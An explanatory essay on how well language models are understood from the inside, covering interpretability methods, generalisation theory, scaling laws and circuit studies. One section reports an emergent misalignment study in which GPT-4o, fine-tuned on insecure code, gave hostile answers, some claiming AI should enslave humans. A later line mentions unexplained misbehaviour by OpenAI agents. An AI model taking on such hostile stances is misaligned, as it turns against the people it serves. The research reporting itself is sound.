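# How well are language models understood from the inside, and does understanding lag behind practice?

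## What would it mean to understand a language model, and who says we do not?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Programmers write a fairly short program that sets up a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions governed by billions of adjustable numbers, but nobody writes the rules by which the model arrives at its probabilities. Those come from training. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and a second program compares the prediction with the word that really follows and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. After hundreds of billions of words, training stops and the numbers are fixed. Researchers call these numbers weights, or parameters, and they hold whatever the model has learned about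 grammar, chemistry or particular people.

The people who build these models therefore know in detail how they made them, but many of them say they do not understand how the models work. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to close that gap by working out what the network computes as it turns text into an answer. A common summary is that researchers understand a model's components and its overall behaviour, but not how it stores a particular fact or belief. Whether that is right depends on what the components are and what counts as understanding them.

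### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is small and old by 2026 standards, but its dimensions are public. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) follows a prompt through it. An example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the prompt, the program looks up a row of 12,288 numbers in a table and adds a second row that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The sum is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Each token position has one such vector throughout the computation, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network reads from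 it and adds to it.

GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. At the position of "is", a head computes a "query" vector from the residual stream there. It also computes a "key" and a "value" from that position and from each earlier one. It multiplies the query with every key, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to average the values. After one more multiplication, it adds the average to the stream at "is". The vector at "is" starts with no information about Merkel and can get it only through attention heads. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, describes attention heads as a "matchmaking service for words".

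The second part of a layer is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which transforms each position's vector separately. It contains hidden units called neurons, 49,152 per layer in GPT-3. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its own input weights, sums the products, and passes the sum through a simple curve that flattens most negative values to about zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then scales its fixed output vector by that activation and adds it to the residual stream. If w is a neuron's list of input weights, u its output vector and f the curve, then the MLP layer adds f(w · x) u, summed over all neurons, to the stream x. A layer contains nothing else apart from some rescaling between steps.

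Two thirds of GPT-3's 175 billion weights are in its MLP layers, where people looking for stored facts have tended to look first. In each of the model's 96 layers, the attention heads use four tables of 12,288 by 12,288 numbers, about 0.6 billion in all. The MLP layer uses two tables, each four times the size of one attention table, for about 1.2 billion. The vocabulary table makes up the rest.

After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at the final position by the vocabulary table again, which gives one score per token. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "German" has the highest probability, the program will usually pick it. It then appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the entire computation again for the next one, so a seven-word reply takes at least seven runs.

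Activations are all the numbers the program computes while processing a prompt (the vectors in the stream, the shares inside the heads, and the outputs of the neurons). They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same.

### Why the arithmetic is not yet an explanation

That description fully specifies every step, so a person with the weights and enough time could do the arithmetic by hand. Suppose someone asks why the model answered "German" and is given all 175 billion weights and every intermediate result. The reply is correct and complete, but they still cannot tell from it whether the model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently, whether it used anything about Merkel in particular or only a German-sounding name, or which weights would have to change if the answer were wrong.

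Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* about the networks of the time, which recognised images or played Go. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define such a network, and students can learn to understand those lines, but the millions of trained weights are much harder to understand. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that what people call understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Engineers can shrink a network that classifies photographs to roughly 100,000 numbers without ruining it, but the smaller version is no more readable than the original. On their account, real understanding would give us an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a good network directly, without training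 it.

They also give a reason to doubt that such a language will come. Most of what a capable network holds comes from the world, which is full of particular facts that no formula generates. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones.

This seems right about facts but less convincing about mechanisms. A list of people and their mother tongues can't be compressed, but the procedure a model uses to look up an entry could be short and the same for every person. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of things a model can learn. It can form a concept, such as a single internal representation for all the ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. It can link concepts into a fact, as when it connects Michael Jordan with basketball. Or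 it can find a principle, a compact procedure that replaces many memorised cases. We should expect short explanations of principles and of the machinery for retrieving facts, but not of the facts themselves.

It is an open question whether people can understand this machinery. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when those networks generalise beyond their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and hold that the whole research programme is hopeless if it is false. They also caution against emphasising compactness alone, since zipping a document makes it compact but no easier to understand.

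Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, by what algorithm and representations it does so, and how the hardware carries out the steps. For neural networks, they write, the hardware end is known essentially completely. A rough version of the scheme for language models has these levels:

- the components, meaning the operations that heads, MLP layers and the final step perform;
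- the learned content, meaning which facts, concepts and procedures the weights hold and in what form;
- the behaviour of the whole, meaning what text the model produces in response to what.

The claim is that researchers understand the first and last levels but not the middle. This is a useful first approximation, but "understand" means something different at each level. Researchers understand the arithmetic that every attention head performs, but what a particular head contributes to the model's answers depends on what it has learned, which only experiments can show. Anyone can observe as much of a model's behaviour as they like and still be unable to predict it, which Trott counts as a separate gap. Developers train a model to predict text, and it turns out to respond sensibly to grammar, to plausibility, and to what a character in a story does or does not know. They had no theory from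 which to predict which of these abilities would appear. Trott compares the situation to engineers training a contraption of cogs and levers to puff out the right patterns of exhaust, then discovering to their surprise that it has learned to drive.

### Who says so, and who objects

The best-known claim that we do not understand language models comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. "Unprecedented" is an overstatement. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and a footnote to the essay lists economies and brain development among things people understand in principle but not in detail. Amodei's claim about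 understanding is more specific than the quotation suggests. When a model summarises a financial document, Amodei writes, nobody can tell precisely why it chose certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. People who look inside the model see matrices of billions of numbers, and it is not obvious how these perform the task.

The same essay reports progress. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features (internal representations of some property of the text) in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at about 3 percent. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. A company could reach that goal while most features remained unmapped.

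Anthropic as a company has made both stronger and milder statements. Its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* says flatly that "nobody understands how large language models work" and compares the problem to the human brain. In November 2026, its interpretability team's web page described being able to explain models' behaviour as a goal, and reported a shift from mapping internal mechanisms to applying its methods to real models. One of those methods trains Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

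Researchers outside Anthropic agree on the main point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose co-authors include people from Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One co-author, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, compared this to growing a tomato, which you can plant, water and weed with no idea how the plant works. He was speaking to Quanta Magazine for *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (April 2025), and he also thought the field was well ahead of where it had been five years before. Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind told the magazine that many things that seem like they must be true of these models turn out not to be when examined more closely.

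The press has made the claim more bluntly. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called it an "indisputable truth" that the companies do not know exactly why or how their models work. Axios based this partly on an explanation that it had requested from ChatGPT and that someone at OpenAI then confirmed, but a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave better evidence when he said, "We certainly have not solved interpretability."

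Some people reject all this, though they do not all reject the same thing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Trott quotes this submission and the reply from Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, that it was "massively against the scientific consensus". Trott has also met resistance within academia, where an anonymous reviewer objected to one of his manuscripts because the workings of transformers were already more or less known. That is true if the reviewer meant the arithmetic, but knowing the arithmetic does not explain what the trained weights do.

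In *The Black Box Myth*, the artist and researcher Salvaggio (2025) objects to how companies use the mystery around language models. He and Amodei hardly differ on the technical question. "We know how LLMs work", Salvaggio writes; they associate words in a vast vector space and produce text that fits the prompt. But he concedes that nobody knows how the network processes "all that math", and he accepts Amodei's statement as accurate about the connections between neurons. He argues that talk of a black box makes a product seem sublime and draws attention away from things the public doesn't know only because a company has chosen not to publish them, such as the training data and the standing instructions it gives the model.

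The phrase "black box" covers two separate complaints. The first is that we cannot look inside. This is true for outsiders using a commercial chatbot, and disclosure would fix it, but the company's own staff, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights, can read every weight and record every activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. The second complaint is that we cannot yet make sense of what we see, and it applies to insiders as well. Scientific American notes that researchers describe even "glass box" systems, whose algorithm, data and model are all open to inspection, as black boxes in some respects. "White box" is no clearer. Some people use it to mean only that a developer can read and adjust every weight, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean that the internal mechanisms contain the reasons for the model's answers. IBM's comparison to heavily tinted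 and warped glass is more accurate than either term.

### Four tests

If the dispute is about making sense of the numbers, it needs a standard for success. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a strict one in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their standard is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose builders could have said what each number in the program meant, that it meant nothing else, and roughly what would happen if they changed it. They judge that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of full understanding by that standard, but they do not calculate the figure.

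Sharkey and colleagues ask for less. To understand a network's decision-making, in their definition, is to know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This is the better starting point, because it allows for partial success and because one can check it. It does run together several abilities that a researcher can have separately. Four are worth keeping apart:

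1. Predict what the model will do with a text that nobody has tried on it. Running the model does not count, since a person who understood nothing could do that.
2. Explain a single output: why this answer, to this prompt.
3. Locate a piece of knowledge, by finding the components that hold or produce it.
4. Change that piece of knowledge, and have everything unrelated stay as it was.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a task. A circuit can match the full model well on average over many examples of the task but badly on individual examples, so it can predict the model's typical behavior without explaining a particular answer. An explanation can also give the right output through steps the model does not take. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an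 explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's intermediate activations, as well as its final output to match the model's. Locating a concept does not always show where to change it. Quanta Magazine reports that even with strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part.

### Ablation, patching and probes

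Most of the evidence on these tests comes from a handful of experimental methods, and each supports some conclusions and not others.

Ablation means switching a component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and seeing how the model's behavior changes. If the model can no longer do a task, the component mattered for that task in that experiment. But the component may also serve many other tasks, and switching it off may have pushed the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If the model can still do the task, that proves even less, because researchers have found models with several independent groups of components that do the same job, and have seen other components take over the work of one they switched off.

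Activation patching means recording an activation while the model processes one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another, to see whether the output changes. Trott illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Coliseum is in". The experimenter measures the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome", which is positive for the first prompt and negative for the second, and then copies activations from the Louvre run into the Coliseum run one place at a time. If copying a single activation moves the measurement back towards its Louvre value, that activation carries information that causally affects the answer. But the method detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both answers are cities, so patching cannot show how the model determines that the answer should be a city, as Sharkey and colleagues point out about a similar pair.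 It also does not show that activations at the same place play the same role for other prompts.

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to detect some property of the text from the model's activations. Given the activations for the word "water" in many sentences, a probe might learn to tell whether the word is a noun ("filled the pool with water") or a verb ("don't forget to water the plants"). Success shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it, because a probe can learn from activations that have no effect on the output. Researchers also have to choose the property and label the examples beforehand, so a probe will not reveal categories in the model that nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe as a hypothesis, then testing it by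 changing the activations and observing what the model does.

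## Can anyone explain why training works or predict how a model will behave?

Researchers are commonly said to understand a model's overall behaviour. If they do, they should be able to explain why training produces a model that works on text it has never seen, and to predict at least roughly what a new model will do. They can do some of both, but the best explanations are for networks much simpler than a language model, and the best predictions are of an average over a large amount of text.

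### Networks that memorise random labels

Training fits a network to particular examples, but its builders want it to do well on other examples too, which researchers call generalising. Statisticians had a theory of generalisation long before language models existed. If a straight line passes close to a hundred points, the fit is evidence of where the next point will fall, because most sets of a hundred points don't lie near any line. A perfect fit by a curve with a hundred adjustable coefficients provides no such evidence, because the curve can be made to pass through almost any hundred points.

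*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this intuition. It concerns the set of all functions a training procedure can choose from, and the set's capacity, meaning how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is finite, with enough examples the error on the training data will very probably be close to the error on new data for every function in the set at once. A larger capacity requires more examples. For a neural network, the set contains every function that some choice of weights can produce, and its capacity grows with the number of weights.

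In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether real networks are inflexible enough for the theorem to be useful. They randomly labeled the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, so that a network could learn the labels only by memorizing them. An image-recognition network with about 1.65 million weights still got 100 percent of the training labels right, but it scored 9.78 percent on new photographs, about what guessing would give. The same network, trained with the same settings on the true labels, scored 100 percent on the training photographs and 85.75 percent on new ones. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network learned 95.2 percent of about a million random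 labels.

These networks can therefore memorise their entire training set. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is how well a set of functions can match random labels. It is close to its maximum for these networks, so the theorem does not rule out any error rate on new photographs.

Even if the training procedure reaches only a small part of what the weights allow, that part includes functions that memorise noise, because Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure on both sets of labels. Regularisation, the name for techniques that discourage memorising, doesn't explain the network's success either. The network scored 85.75 percent without two such techniques, penalising large weights and cropping the photographs at random, and 89.05 percent with both.

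Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that none of this refutes the theorem. Its condition does not hold, so it gives no guarantee, and something else must explain why the network still generalises.

### What later theory explains, and for which networks

Part of the answer came from a second oddity, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described in 2019 and called double descent. Textbooks teach that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because the model starts to fit noise. Belkin's team showed that the error often falls again if the model keeps growing past the point where it can fit every training example.

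Linear regression shows how it can happen. Suppose there are *n* examples and *d* adjustable coefficients. When *d* is about equal to *n*, roughly one setting of the coefficients fits all the examples, and that setting may be extreme. When *d* is much larger, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, so the training procedure determines which one is reached. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes the coefficients a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error. If it starts from zero, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. Adding coefficients makes more perfect fits possible, so the smallest one gets smaller, and small coefficients tend to produce a smoother function.

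Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that there was never much of a mystery. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with each higher power, will fit a straight line with a straight line and can still fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson also points to an older theorem that covers such cases. For a function *h* and *n* training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

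R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here R(h) is the error rate on new data, R̂(h) is the error rate on the training data, and P(h) is the weight one assigns to function h before seeing any data. If one gives high weight to functions that take few bits to write down, the theorem guarantees that a network that fits the training data and compresses to a small enough file will do well on new data. A network that has memorised random labels will not compress that far, because the labels have no pattern, so compressibility distinguishes the two cases that capacity could not. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

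That is real progress, but Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that it leaves a gap. The guarantee is useful only if the functions that fit the data are also compressible. The theorem does not establish this, because it depends on what photographs and texts are like. The theorem also applies only to a network that has already been trained. Wilson calls it an open question why training produces compressible networks and why this tendency seems stronger in larger ones. Wilson adds that many language models do not have more weights than data. A model with 20 training tokens for every weight differs in this respect from a network that can memorise all its training data.

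For deeper networks, theorists often study what happens as the layers become infinitely wide. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review the results. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, the wider a network is, the less each weight has to move to change the output. In the limit the weights hardly move at all, and a straight-line approximation can replace the network:

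f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ stands for all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇f for how much the output changes as each weight changes. Training then reduces to a form of linear regression. Theorists can solve it exactly and predict the error on new data from the design of the network and the statistics of the data.

The activations inside such a network, however, barely change during training. Unlike real networks, it never develops internal representations suited to its task, so the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. Theorists call this the lazy regime. They also found a rich regime, in which the last layer's starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/width rather than 1/√width. The other weights then have to move further to compensate, and even an infinitely wide network learns new representations.

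The rich regime is harder to solve but has been more useful in practice. Studying it has shown how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) should change with width, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the mathematics does not fully account for how well this works at the widths people use. Exact solutions exist for infinitely wide lazy networks, for networks without nonlinear steps, and for some small networks on artificial data, but nobody has one for a full transformer trained on ordinary text.

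### Is a general theory coming?

Simon and colleagues think a theory of training is possible, and propose to call it learning mechanics. They admit that engineers still train networks mostly by methods found through trial and error, and make little use of theory. Their optimism comes from regularities that nobody had reason to expect.

One of these concerns how sharply the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, curves around the current weights. Gradient descent is like taking a series of steps towards the bottom of a valley. If the learning rate is η and the curvature is λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. Experimenters who trained networks on the full dataset at every step found that the curvature in the most sharply curved direction rises to about 2/η, the threshold of instability,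 and then hovers there. Theorists have since explained that it stops rising because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter ground. Their equations closely match the path of the weights in experiments, but they still can't explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that part of our ignorance about training may be permanent. They compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each adjustment feeds back into the next, and the course of training depends on the data. An engineer could not remove these properties without changing how networks learn.

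This is a strong objection to predicting individual weights, which Simon and colleagues also consider nearly hopeless, but a weaker one to laws about averages. A simple equation predicts a gas's pressure even though nobody can follow every molecule. There is also evidence that networks with different random starting weights end up with similar internal representations, although how similar depends on the measure. The objection has more force when the goal is to predict whether a particular training run will produce a particular ability or fault.

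Even if the theory that Simon and colleagues propose succeeded completely, much of the original question would remain open. They expect it to describe coarse statistics and to be too low-level to settle by itself what anything inside a model means. To learn how a model connects Angela Merkel with German, for example, researchers would still have to take trained networks apart, as they have done with some small ones. There may also be less demand for a theory than one would expect. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether to attribute a network's behaviour to its neurons, its layers, the training procedure or the data, and that the success of simply making models bigger has reduced the need to find out.

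### Forecasting the loss

Companies can make models bigger with some confidence because they can forecast the result, at least by one measure. To compute a language model's loss, take a text that was not in the training data. For each token, find the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, take its natural logarithm, and drop the minus sign. The loss is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to their losses:

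L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of weights, and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The researchers chose the five constants to fit their measurements rather than deriving them from theory, and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

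The same team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's model-size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding these to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94, which means the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about one in seven.

The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The printed formula fitted these results badly, partly because its constants had been rounded, and a small change in an exponent matters when D is in the billions. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected constants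 are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives 1.97, close to 1.94, but it leads to quite different advice. With the printed constants, doubling Chinchilla's training text would lower the loss by 0.029 and doubling its weights by only 0.018, so the developers should have spent more of their budget on text. With the corrected constants, either change lowers the loss by about 0.017. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit implies about 70 tokens per weight and theirs about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann's team actually used, based on two other methods.

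The fitting method still matters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits Chinchilla data and gets different constants depending on whether the program matches the losses or their logarithms. Hoffmann's procedure is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). It is risky to read much into E, the supposed floor, because it moved from 1.69 to 1.82 when the total moved by only 0.03.

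No one knows why the formula has this shape, either. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them based on patterns in the data, but Simon and colleagues report that none can reliably predict the exponents in advance for realistic models. They compare such regularities to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers could use for decades before Newton explained them.

### From the loss to particular abilities

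A developer who can predict a model's loss still can't predict what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a new model gives these answers a probability of 90 percent where the old one gave them 1 percent. The new model is fairly good at arithmetic and the old one was hopeless, but this improvement lowers the loss by only 0.00045 (the natural logarithm of 90, about 4.5, divided by 10,000). That is far less than the difference between the two Chinchilla fits. The same drop could also come from a tiny improvement on every kind of text, with almost no gain in arithmetic.

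An ability can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If an answer is ten tokens long and every token has to be right, a model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time will get the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time, and one that gets each token right 95 percent of the time will do so about 60 percent of the time. These figures assume that errors on different tokens are independent, which they seldom are, but the effect does not depend on that assumption. Researchers can sometimes forecast such a score by measuring smaller models on the same task, but they have to know beforehand which task to measure.

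The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune their models by training them further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful replies to questions. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, sometimes in ways that have no obvious connection to the examples.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code contained security flaws that the reply did not mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

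Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intend. In another version of the experiment, the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The fine-tuned model did not become hostile, so bad code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. The results apparently differed because the two sets of examples implied different things about whoever was writing the code. The training loss could not have revealed this, because it measured only how well the model reproduced the replies in the examples.

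Later work explains part of this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shift on the training prompts overlapped substantially with the shift on unrelated test questions, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed something that both kinds of prompt use. The models' activations on the test questions before fine-tuning also helped predict how badly they would answer those questions afterwards. Varying the learning schedule revealed no strong alternative that fitted the narrow examples equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere, so the effect does not look like an accident of one schedule. These results help predict where the damage will appear, but they do not explain why careless code and hostility to humans should be connected inside a model.

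Developers have the same difficulty outside such experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

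## Which computations inside a model have been worked out?

Researchers have worked out complete computations only in very small networks. In the models people use every day, they have traced parts of a computation on selected prompts. The small networks are worth examining in detail because they show what a complete explanation looks like.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its only task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 31 comes after 30. The network had to learn the task from 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

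The network learned to use trigonometry. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, the number *a* sits at the angle 2πa/113, and adding *b* means turning by a further 2πb/113. Turning past the starting point has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network stores a position on the circle as the cosine and sine of its angle, and computes with them in three steps.

1. The table that turns tokens into vectors holds cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each number *a*. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers sit on neighbouring marks. With k = 14, they are 14 marks apart.
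2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the values for *a* and *b* according to two textbook formulas: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a full turn, so the correct *c* gets the highest score.

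With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands one mark away from the correct position, because 14 × 8 = 112, and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

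Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple expressions, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy did not change. When they deleted everything from the output scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the deleted part was mostly noise. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse.

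The explanation also accounted for a sudden improvement during training. The network quickly memorised its training pairs, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then climbed to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training with only those frequencies, or without them. They found that the circular method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes and had grown steadily from then on. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. They still had no way to predict when a jump would happen.

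An explanation of one network may not hold for another, even when both do the same arithmetic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later experiments in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for modular addition. Networks also learn multiplication modulo a prime number, but researchers who looked for frequencies in those networks found nearly every frequency present, and the method seemed much harder to work out.

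*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been using the wrong coordinates. Writing every number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into addition of the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size makes a few clean frequencies appear again. Some of the apparent disorder in larger models may have a similar cause, but researchers have no general method for finding the right coordinates.

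### How a model continues a repeated pattern

The second well-understood mechanism occurs in real language models. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the obvious next word is "Sally". A model can predict it with an attention head called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule such a head follows: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, predict B. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, researchers first found induction heads in models with two layers of attention and no MLP layers.

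The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". The other, the induction head, computes a query at the second "Aunt" that matches the key of any position whose previous token was "Aunt". It therefore attends to the first "Sally" and copies that token's identity forward, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next word.

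This doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the same two heads can continue a repeated string of nonsense. An induction head is therefore a procedure that can be described briefly and replaces many memorised cases. It is also an example of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They had causal evidence for this in small models, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones.

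### Following one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Reading weights directly, as Nanda and colleagues did, is much harder in a production model, where a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating concepts that are mixed together.

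Each unit of the transcoder, called a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalises the transcoder for departing from the real MLP outputs and for using many features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

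Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", a rough copy of the original. On a smaller model with 18 layers, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's for half of the prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy in two ways. They add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they fix each head's attention pattern to match the original's. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

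With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, to which each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection. An attribution graph shows features as points and these contributions as arrows. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts, and the researchers group related features by hand. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the activations of the same features in that model and observing what it writes.

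*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the whole sentence or worked out Texas first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

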